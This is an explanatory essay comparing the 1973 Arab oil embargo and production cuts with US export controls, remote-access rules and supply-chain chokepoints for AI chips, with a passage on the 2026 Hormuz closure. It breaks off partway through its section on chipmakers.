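# The 1973 Arab oil embargo as an analogy for semiconductor chokepoints in AI competition

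## How the 1973 oil embargo worked

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and a few other countries that they accused of supporting Israel. By January, the official price of Gulf oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. Writers on AI competition now compare the embargo to restrictions on AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, because a few firms and countries can withhold those too. Colvin (2024), in *Semiconductors are ‘the new oil.’ That has major implications for business*, listed the parallels in Fortune, and Lo, in *Computer chips are the new oil*, called Taiwan the new Saudi Arabia. Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, told American policymakers that oil is a better guide to AI than the usual comparison with nuclear technology. Ke (2026),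 in *Is Chips the New Oil?*, compared Washington's licensing of AI chips with the embargoes of the 1970s, but noted that the oil producers wanted to punish importers, while the chip rules are meant to slow a rival.

Colvin and Lo both start from Daniel Yergin's history of oil, *The Prize*, first published in 1991. It has a chapter on 1973 called "The Oil Weapon", and its prologue contains a much-quoted prediction that mastery would come "as much from a computer chip as from a barrel of oil". (Colvin dates the line to 2008, the year of a reissue, while Lo quotes it from the 1991 edition.) The prediction is about where power would come from, and the events of 1973 are more useful for understanding how anyone might withhold chips.

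The oil and semiconductor cases both involve a chokepoint, a stage of supply that few suppliers control and buyers cannot quickly replace. Even suppliers who dominate a market have no leverage if buyers can buy elsewhere, as Arab producers found when they embargoed oil in 1967.

### The failure of 1967

On June 6, 1967, the second day of the Six-Day War, Arab governments agreed to deny oil to countries that helped Israel, an effort that was over by September. They did not agree on which countries those were. Iraq, Kuwait, Algeria and Bahrain refused to sell to the United States and Britain, while Syria stopped all its exports to avoid naming any countries. Oil that reached a permitted European port could go on to a forbidden one. The emir of Kuwait even suggested to the American ambassador that the oil companies alter their shipping papers.

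Knowledge Problem's *The Revenue Effect of Oil Embargoes* repeats Yergin's conclusion in *The Prize* that the selective embargo had clearly failed within a month and that the countries that imposed it lost the most, since they gave up revenue and got nothing for it.

Poor coordination was part of the trouble, but the larger part was that the world had oil to spare, much of it in Texas. In *The 1973 Oil Crisis*, a keynote address for Columbia University's energy policy centre, Yergin (2023) explained that the Texas Railroad Commission had since the 1930s held output below what the state's wells could produce, to stop gluts from making prices collapse. This unintentionally gave the United States spare capacity, meaning output that a supplier can add quickly when others stop.

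That cushion was gone by 1973. World oil consumption more than doubled between 1960 and 1972. In 1971 the commission let Texas producers pump at full capacity, but this still did not cover American demand. American dependence on net oil imports rose from 22 percent in 1965 to 37 percent in 1973 (Darmstadter 2014). By Yergin's figures, world spare capacity was down to about 1 percent by the third quarter of 1973. Saudi Arabia had replaced the United States as the swing producer, the supplier whose decisions balance the market.

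King Faisal of Saudi Arabia remembered the losses of 1967, but in August 1973 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, persuaded him to consider making oil part of the plan for a new war. Sadat succeeded because the oil market was tight.

### Three decisions, two organisations

People use "the embargo" as a single name for three separate decisions: one about price, one about total output, and one about who could buy oil.

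Two organisations with similar names made the decisions in 1973. OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, dates from 1960 and has non-Arab members such as Iran and Venezuela. Several of OPEC's Arab members set up OAPEC, the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries, in 1968, after the 1967 embargo failed.

| Date | Who acted | What they decided | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
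| October 16, 1973 | Six Gulf members of OPEC | Posted price up 70 percent, to $5.12 | Price |
| October 17 | Arab oil ministers (OAPEC) | Output down 5 percent a month | Production cut |
| October 19–23 | Arab producers | No sales to the United States, then none to the Netherlands | Embargo |
| November 5 | Arab producers | Output down to 25 percent below September | Production cut |
| November 18 | Arab oil ministers | No further 5 percent cut for the European Economic Community | Production cut |
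| November 23 | Arab summit | No sales to Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa | Embargo |
| December 22 | Six Gulf members of OPEC | Posted price up to $11.65 from January 1 | Price |
| December 25 | Arab oil ministers | January cut cancelled | Production cut |
| March 18, 1974 | Arab oil ministers, except Libya's | Sales to the United States resume | Embargo |

The posted price was the official price that governments used to calculate what the oil companies owed them. The companies set it until the 1970s. Early in that decade the exporters bargained it up in steps of 35 or 90 cents, and on October 16, 1973, six of them raised it on their own. One of the six was Iran, which was not an Arab country, took no part in the embargo, and kept selling oil. *The Arab Oil Embargo*, a retrospective from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mistakenly credits the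 October price rise to OAPEC, the organization of Arab oil exporters. This mistake hides the fact that a country could take the higher price without joining the political campaign.

The production cut came a day later and affected every buyer. Each month's 5 percent cut applied to the previous month's output, so after six months production would have fallen to 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74 percent, of its starting level. But on November 5, less than three weeks after the first cut, the producers announced a cut almost that deep.

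The embargo itself was a refusal to sell oil to named countries. Before it was imposed on the United States, American cargo planes were already delivering arms to Israel. They landed in daylight because crosswinds in the Azores had delayed their planned night arrival. The Arab producers banned oil sales to the United States after President Nixon sent Congress a request, on October 19, for $2.2 billion to help Israel.

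### What the oil companies did with the cargoes

Oil is fungible, meaning that a barrel from one seller can replace one from another, apart from some differences in quality. In 1973 the big oil companies were well placed to make these substitutions. In *Daniel Yergin — Oil destroyed Hitler, fracking destroyed Putin*, an interview with Patel, Yergin described how a single company would produce oil in the Middle East, ship it on its own tankers, refine it in Europe or America and sell it at its petrol stations.

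Suppose an oil company has one Saudi cargo bound for New Jersey and one Iranian cargo bound for Japan. If the Saudi government bans shipments to the United States, the company can send the Saudi oil to Japan and the Iranian oil to New Jersey, and the ban changes nothing except for some extra freight. But if Saudi Arabia doesn't pump its cargo at all, the company has only one cargo to divide between two customers. Penn State's *The Oil Weapon*, a course summary of Yergin's chapter, likewise concludes that the production cuts did more than the embargo, because traders can get around an embargo by rerouting oil.

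On December 14, CIA (1973) compared the losses that the Arab plan would have caused in the first quarter of 1974 if nobody diverted any oil with the losses the agency by then expected. The United States stood to lose 13 percent of expected consumption in both cases. Western Europe's loss fell from 18 percent to 13 percent, while Japan's rose from 6 percent to 19 percent. The embargo's chief target was therefore expected to lose the same share of its consumption as Western Europe, and a much smaller share than Japan. The agency attributed the changes mainly to where non-Arab oil was going.

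These were forecasts, and the analysts admitted having very little information on actual shipments. Eleven days later the Arab ministers cancelled the January cut, so the real losses may well have been smaller than forecast. The pattern still fits other accounts. According to CSIS, the companies' willingness to spread the cuts undermined the attempt to single out particular countries, and Japanese buyers spent the winter looking for replacement oil at almost any price.

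The queues at American petrol stations, the best-known images of the crisis, are poor evidence of how well the embargo worked. Yergin blames them mainly on US government rules that controlled the price of oil and allocated petrol between regions by an inflexible formula, so some places ran short while others had too much. Scattered shortages had begun in the summer of 1973, months before any Arab government refused to sell.

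### How much oil was missing, and what that did to the price

The figure usually attributed to *The Prize* is a net loss of 4.4 million barrels a day, or about 9 percent of the non-communist world's supply. Yergin's Columbia address supports the percentage, putting the net loss at 9 percent of total supply and 14 percent of internationally traded oil, but it gives no figure in barrels. CSIS puts the loss at about 4 million barrels a day, roughly 7 percent of consumption before the embargo.

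The two estimates are closer than they look. If 4.4 million barrels a day was 9 percent of supply, the total was about 49 million, and if 4 million was 7 percent, the total was about 57 million. Much of that gap probably comes from whether the total includes the communist countries. The 4.4 million figure is plausible, but "about 4 million, or 7 to 9 percent" is safer. The choice of total also affects how large the shortage looks. Patel, for example, put the fall in global supply at about 15 percent, which is close to Yergin's share for traded oil and overstates the shortage by more than half.

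How can the loss of one barrel in eleven go with a price nearly four times higher? The standard answer is that people could not do without oil at short notice. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Call its size e. If e stays constant along the demand curve, then Q1/Q0 = (P1/P0)^(-e), where Q is quantity, P is price, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Solving for the price gives:

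P1/P0 = (Q1/Q0)^(-1/e)

If the price elasticity of demand (e) is 0.1, a 9 percent cut in the oil supply means the price has to rise to 0.91^(-1/0.1), or 2.6 times its old level, before buyers cut their consumption to match. If e is 0.05, the price has to rise to 6.6 times its old level. From a starting price of $3.01 a barrel, oil would reach about $7.70 in the first case and nearly $20 in the second.

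The actual posted price rose to $11.65, 3.9 times its starting level. An elasticity of 0.07 reproduces that increase exactly, which would mean the shortage explains all of it. But the elasticities here are illustrative, and small changes in them change the result greatly. With an elasticity of 0.1, nearly half of the increase must have another cause, and OPEC's pricing is the obvious candidate. The formula can't settle which explanation is right, because the elasticity can't be determined from the price alone.

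A more basic problem is that the formula describes a price that moves until supply and demand meet, whereas six governments announced the posted price at a meeting. The shortage helped them make it stick, because the market was tight and buyers were frightened. But the shortage alone doesn't easily explain why the price stayed up after the Arab producers had restored their output. Fear mattered too, because nobody knew at the time that the net loss was only 9 percent, and companies and governments bid for cargoes as if it might be far worse.

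### What the producers asked for and what they got

The Arab governments wanted the United States to stop backing Israel, and above all to make Israel give up the land it had captured in 1967. Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, had taken that message to Washington in April 1973, six months before the war.

The Arab producers did not win their main demand. Washington went on supporting Israel, and when the embargo ended Israel still held most of the Sinai, along with the West Bank, the Golan Heights and East Jerusalem. The producers did get American attention. Henry Kissinger, by then both secretary of state and national security adviser, spent months travelling between the two sides. On January 18, 1974, Israel agreed to pull its forces back to the east side of the Suez Canal, and it finished the withdrawal in early March. About two weeks later the Arab ministers lifted the embargo,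 citing "continued US efforts toward peace in the Middle East".

The war itself gave Kissinger enough reason to mediate, so that sequence does not show that Arab states traded oil for territory. In late October, American forces had gone on nuclear alert over Soviet moves in the region. By the spring, Sadat and Kissinger both thought that the United States could not keep mediating while Arab states refused to sell it oil, so the producers lifted the embargo partly to preserve the negotiations that Sadat had gone to war to get.

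The pressure had more effect on countries that were not its main target. CSIS reports that Japan and parts of Europe, which depended far more on imports, re-examined their policies towards Israel and the Arab states, straining the Western alliance. The producers also rewarded the European Economic Community by exempting it from the production cut due after November 18, although the Netherlands, a member, stayed under embargo until July 1974.

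The economic damage was heavy everywhere. CSIS cites an estimate that the price shock shrank the American economy by about 2.5 percent, and American unemployment rose from 4.9 to 8.5 percent between 1973 and 1975. But the damage came from the higher oil price, which was not part of the political demands and outlasted them.

### Was the embargo only a gesture?

In Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, Darmstadter called the embargo "largely symbolic" and argued that the price rise did the harm. Iran and Venezuela never joined, and rerouting spared the targeted countries any major disruption. Showing that the embargo worked would require statistical evidence of sustained export restrictions, which he says does not exist.

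Yergin treats 1973 as a real use of the oil weapon, which was effective because the market had no slack. Distinguishing the embargo on named countries from the production cut resolves much of his disagreement with Darmstadter. Yergin bases his argument on the cut and the panic, while Darmstadter's best points are about the embargo. Darmstadter seems to be right about the embargo, since the CIA forecast that the United States would lose the same share of its oil with or without diversions, and no larger a share than Western Europe.

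Darmstadter goes further, writing that production in OPEC as a whole, and in Saudi Arabia in particular, stayed essentially unchanged during the war and for some time afterwards. He doubts that anyone can prove the Saudis held back enough oil to support the new price. In his view, rising American demand and nervous stockpiling caused much of the price increase. This is hard to reconcile with Yergin's figure of 9 percent or the CSIS figure of 4 million barrels a day. Timing may explain part of the difference, since yearly averages can hide a cut that began in October and started to unwind at Christmas. OPEC's total also combines the countries that cut production with countries like Iran that did not. On balance, the production cut looks real but brief. Darmstadter's doubts are more persuasive about why the price stayed high after the cut ended.

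Yergin drew modest lessons in 2023, saying that the circumstances behind the oil weapon were past and that importers should diversify their sources of supply, a rule he takes from Winston Churchill. When he talks about AI, he mostly discusses electricity. In 2024 he told Patel of a projection that data centres would go from about 4 percent of American power use to 10 percent by 2030, and repeated a Central Asian politician's remark that AI would be "the true source of power in the future". He came nearer to chokepoints in a podcast with Blackmon, where he discussed China's dominance in rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, weapons and electronics. Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, compared China's controls on those metals directly with the Arab embargo and found an important difference in method: Beijing works through regulation, so it can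 shape how foreign firms adapt without refusing outright to sell to anyone.

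## How American export controls withhold AI chips

The United States, like China, withholds goods through regulation. An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the rules for AI chips and handles the licence applications. In 1973 a Saudi minister could forbid an oil shipment to New Jersey, whereas a chip seller has to work out whether a sale needs a licence, apply for one and wait for a decision.

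Whether officials approve an export license depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason not to. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application separately. The government can therefore tighten or loosen supply a great deal by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

### Which chips the rules cover

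Regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that is no longer the company's best, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that figure by 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800. Weaker chips also fall into it if their performance is high enough relative to their area.

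The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first rules on October 7, 2022. They covered AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making advanced chips. The rules applied to a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had a slower connection. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,370 but fast memory, which is useful for running models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence.

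Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a foundry in Taiwan makes most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law can cover advanced chips made abroad with American software or machinery, even if they never enter the United States. Practically all foreign factories that make advanced chips use such software or machinery. The rule therefore gives the United States a kind of control over other countries' exports that Saudi Arabia did not have over Iranian oil in 1973.

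The controls also reach chips that Chinese firms design themselves. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that, after the October 2023 changes, foundries needed a licence to send chips to certain blacklisted Chinese designers.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and eighteen months later formally repealed it and brought in a narrower rule.

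### An order from Malaysia

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the government takes comments.

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 1,000 H200s, already built into servers. Whether the order needs a licence depends on who ultimately owns the company.

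If the owners are Malaysian, the exporter now needs a licence because of the destination alone. The rule applies the same requirement to exports to Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers all five countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which controlled chips reach a forbidden buyer through a third party or country.

The destination licence does not apply if the parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that this exemption depends on monthly reports to the government.

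The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sales of AI chips to Chinese-owned companies have required a licence since November 17, 2023, even when those companies are outside China.

Assembling the servers in another country doesn't avoid these controls. American export law normally exempts foreign goods with only a small share of American content. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company can't use that exemption if it knows the chips inside will go to a data centre that the new rule restricts. The law firm also describes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

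The early effect on trade may have been broader than the rule requires. On November 26, The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Partners such as Dell and Supermicro reportedly passed this on to buyers. The report relied on three unnamed people, and none of the three companies had commented when it appeared. It was also unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. If the halt also covered American-owned buyers, Nvidia was withholding more than the law required. That would be understandable for a company under investigation, but it would make the effect of the rule itself hard to measure.

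### A Chinese company renting chips abroad

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own. With remote access, it sends work over a network to a data centre in another country and gets the results back, while the chips stay where they are.

For years, it was legal to provide a customer with computing power over a network even when selling that customer the same chips would have needed a licence. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau advised in January 2009 that this service was not subject to export rules because nothing had been exported, and it repeated this position in 2014. The November rule leaves that reasoning partly in place and regulates the chips instead. It requires a licence to supply them to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing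 power to companies based in China or owned by a company based there.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. This is strict, since the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

Suppose a Chinese-owned company wants to rent 1,000 H200s from a data centre in Japan. Japan isn't one of the five diversion-risk countries, so shipping the chips there for Japanese customers needs no licence under the new rule, but renting all 1,000 to the Chinese-owned company does. Whoever supplies or transfers the chips, which can include the data centre's operator, must apply for the licence, not the customer. The operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between two sites, because linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster.

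The requirement also applies if the chips originally went to Japan for another purpose and the operator takes on the Chinese customer later. Operators that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence. Officials review applications case by case, so they may grant one.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The American ownership exemption from the Malaysian example removes the licence requirement for the destination, but an American cloud company that rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese firm still falls under the remote access control.

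### Denial or bargaining?

The Arab producers withheld oil to win a concession and meant to resume sales once they had won enough of it. A supplier can also withhold goods to deny the buyer a capability, and then selling defeats the purpose, whatever the buyer offers. One way to tell the two aims apart is to ask what would make the supplier resume sales.

By that test, the November rule is about denial. Its stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, which the bureau says could support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. The rule sets no condition that China could meet to have it lifted. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

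The United States has allowed some sales of less advanced chips to China. In July 2025, three months after restricting the H20, the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences to sell the chip there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had used the restriction in the negotiations. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, whereas no government under the 1973 embargo told its companies to turn down Arab oil.

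Lutnick also said the sales were meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That goal differs from denying China chips or winning a concession from Beijing, and it depends on buyers of second-rate chips putting less effort into replacing them.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received a 25 percent share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on January 15. As Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, the revision replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review and came alongside higher American tariffs on chips of the same performance.

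The rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of a chip such as the H200 to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive of the same product. The exporter must also show that the sales won't take foundry capacity from American orders, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

These terms look like partial denial, since officials were willing to let China have good chips as long as the United States had more of them. The revenue share is harder to explain this way, because it falls on Nvidia's sales and requires no change in Chinese policy. It gives Washington a financial reason to approve exports despite its own security argument against them.

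In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned anything from them. The November rule's summary lists no change to the January policy, so H200 applications still appear to get case-by-case review.

The clearest bargain involved a rule about companies rather than a particular chip. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted firms to companies that those firms majority-owned. After Trump met Xi Jinping in October, China suspended its newest rare-earth controls, and in exchange the United States suspended the ownership rule. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the pause to end on November 9, 2026, unless the government extended it.

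So the contrast with OAPEC is strongest for the most advanced chips, which Washington has kept out of negotiations, and weaker for older chips and the blacklist. It also may not last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury has also led the trade talks with China, and officials who handle both could decide to ease the controls in exchange for trade concessions.

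The rule does resemble the Arab embargo in how it treats third countries. Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export system. Malaysia can improve its position by policing its data centres, much as European governments in 1973 could hope for more oil by changing their stance on Israel.

### How chips leak

In 1973, oil companies could legally supply an embargoed country by rerouting cargoes. A Chinese company that wants an H200 has fewer legal substitutes, so a leak usually means a controlled chip has reached a buyer who was not supposed to have it.

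On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 chip, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. The smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

Court cases show that chips are diverted, but not how many. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling would seriously weaken the controls across most of that range, but would be a minor problem at the low end.

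Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On December 3, he told senators he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Separately, American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

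Remote access has no counterpart in the oil trade, because oil has to be delivered to the place where it is burned. Unlike smuggling, renting chips remotely was mostly lawful until November, so the amount that Chinese companies used is weak evidence of how well the controls were enforced. A rented chip also stays in a known building with an operator who can cut the customer off, whereas nobody can cut off the user of a smuggled chip.

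### Two other precedents for denial

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom is a closer match for Washington's aim with chip controls than the oil embargo is. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods without a treaty, and each government enforced them under its own law, so weak enforcement in one country could undo the work of the rest. In the early 1980s, for example, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

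The chip rules depend less on allied consent, since the United States claims legal authority over the foreign-made chips directly. President Reagan tried something similar in 1982, when he barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months. He had imposed the original sanctions over martial law in Poland, so they also combined denial with political pressure. The United States has more leverage now because chip factories need American machinery, but the pipeline dispute suggests that allied governments will resist if their own companies stand to lose enough money.

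Nuclear controls add checks after delivery. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept international inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material and treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The November rule continues to apply to a chip through later changes of use, which is closer to nuclear safeguards than to anything OAPEC did with oil. Russell and McGravey preferred oil to nuclear technology as a guide to AI, which makes some sense for a product that companies sell by the million.

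Unlike the plutonium figure, the 12 million TPP limit has no physical basis, since adding a 758th H200 makes nothing new possible. China has also not promised to forgo advanced AI, and no international inspectors visit the data centres. The bureau relies mainly on exporters and operators to identify their customers, and those companies earn money from the sales they are supposed to refuse.

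## Taiwan, China and other points where chip supply can be cut

Governments other than Washington could also keep an AI chip from a buyer. Nvidia's H200 depends on companies in at least four countries, and at several stages a single company handles most of the production.

### One chip, four countries

Among chip designers, Nvidia sells more AI computing capacity than Google, Amazon, AMD or China's Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the model before the H200.

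Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use it, as Pham and Scholten point out in *The Chain of Peace* (2026). Since 2019 the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML would need to ship one to China. ASML may also be able to switch off machines already in use. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, describes 2024 reports that it can do this remotely, and says the Netherlands assessed this in simulations of an invasion of Taiwan.

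The factory belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which had a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9 percent, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

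Those shares cover contract manufacturing of every kind, including cheap chips for cars and appliances. Kumar puts TSMC's share of advanced chips above 90 percent. His claim that TSMC makes more than half of the world's chips is probably a slip. Courtney Donovan Smith writes in a Taiwan News column that Taiwan as a whole makes about a fifth of all semiconductors and does over half of contract manufacturing.

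An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and placed close to the processor. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50 percent of second-quarter HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent (the figures add up to 101). Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Both companies are South Korean, so the change in the lead doesn't affect which government could stop their shipments.

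The last stage is packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips too. In 2025, it still had to send chips from its new Arizona factory to Taiwan for packaging.

| Stage | Leading company | Share | Governments that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Largest seller | United States |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All extreme ultraviolet machines | Netherlands, United States |
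| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of foundry market; over 90% of advanced chips | Taiwan, United States |
| Memory | SK hynix (South Korea) | 50% of HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Largest supplier | Taiwan, United States |

The United States appears in every row because its export law applies to foreign factories that use American machinery or software. ASML even builds the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

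### Could Taiwan do what Saudi Arabia did?

Taiwan has a larger share of the chip market than Saudi Arabia had of the oil market in 1973, when it pumped about 13 percent of the world's oil. But Saudi Arabia's power came from King Faisal's freedom to sell less oil, and Taiwan is much less free to sell fewer chips.

Lo argues in his column that Taiwan has become more important to Washington than any single ally, perhaps even Israel, and will get ever greater security guarantees. Taiwan therefore resembles Saudi Arabia as a supplier under American protection, not as a participant in the October 1973 embargo. Lo also suggests that the United States might eventually destroy Taiwan's chip industry in its effort to cut off China.

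Taiwan's government could refuse to license exports of TSMC's chips, but doing so against American wishes would be close to self-destructive. TSMC relies on American software and machinery, and North American customers provide about three-quarters of its revenue. Taiwan also gets most of its weapons from the United States and counts on American help if China attacks.

Taiwan's dependence on American companies would not by itself rule out an embargo. In 1973 American oil companies still owned most of Aramco, which pumped the Saudi oil, and it carried out the king's cuts anyway. China's military threat to Taiwan is a larger difference between the two cases, since Saudi Arabia had no powerful neighbour claiming the whole country.

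Taiwan usually acts alongside Washington when it withholds chips. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list. It came closest to using chips as leverage on its own in a small dispute with South Africa that year. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and told it to leave Pretoria. On September 23, Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 products there, including chips. Two days later, before the restrictions took effect, Taiwan suspended them and said South Africa had asked for talks.

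Like OAPEC's embargo, this was an attempt to win a political concession. It is weak evidence of how such a threat would work on a large buyer, because South Africa gets most of its chips inside finished goods. South Africa also supplies platinum-group metals that chipmakers need, so it could retaliate by withholding them.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

A war or blockade could cut off Taiwan's chip exports even if Taiwan did not choose to withhold them. The closest recent parallel for oil began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by largely closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

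In its August 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, the US Energy Information Administration estimates that oil shipments through the strait fell 77 percent, from 21.6 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2025 to 4.9 million in the second quarter of 2026. Shipments of liquefied natural gas fell 92 percent. The agency warns that it may revise these numbers because tracking signals from ships in the strait have become especially unreliable.

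The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged $69 a barrel in 2025. According to the EIA's July figures, it reached a monthly average of $117 in April, then fell to $85 in June, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the conflict. Fighting resumed, and the price averaged $124 in October before falling below $100 on November 4, according to the EIA's November edition.

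At the worst point, in May 2026, Middle Eastern producers had shut down 10.9 million barrels a day of output, equal to about 10 percent of world consumption in 2025. That is slightly more than the 7 to 9 percent lost in 1973, when the posted price nearly quadrupled. In 2026 the monthly average price never reached twice the 2025 level. The comparison is rough because the 1973 figure is a net loss, while the 2026 figure does not subtract extra output elsewhere.

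Stored oil explains much of the difference. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which governments founded in 1974 in response to the first oil crisis, reports in *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) that the market was already in surplus, with 8.2 billion barrels in storage. The IEA also coordinated a release of 400 million barrels. Yergin nevertheless called the closure "the mother of all supply shocks" in Bridgewater's *How the Iran War Is Reshaping the Energy Map*.

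How hard the closure hit buyers depended mainly on where they bought their oil. About 80 percent of the oil that passed through the strait in 2025 went to Asia, according to IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could not have kept their supplies by changing their policy towards Israel, as some countries hoped to do in 1973. The United States separately blockaded Iranian ports, which did target a single country, but with warships rather than a refusal to sell.

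### What the closure did to chipmakers

Taiwan's chip industry was badly exposed to a cut in supplies from Qatar. Qatar supplied 34 percent of the island's LNG in 2025, enough for about 16 percent of its electricity, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, a memo by Simorre (2026) for the French institute Ifri. Qatar also supplied 86 percent of Taiwan's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling and leak detection. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) put Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88 percent, up from 46 percent four years earlier.

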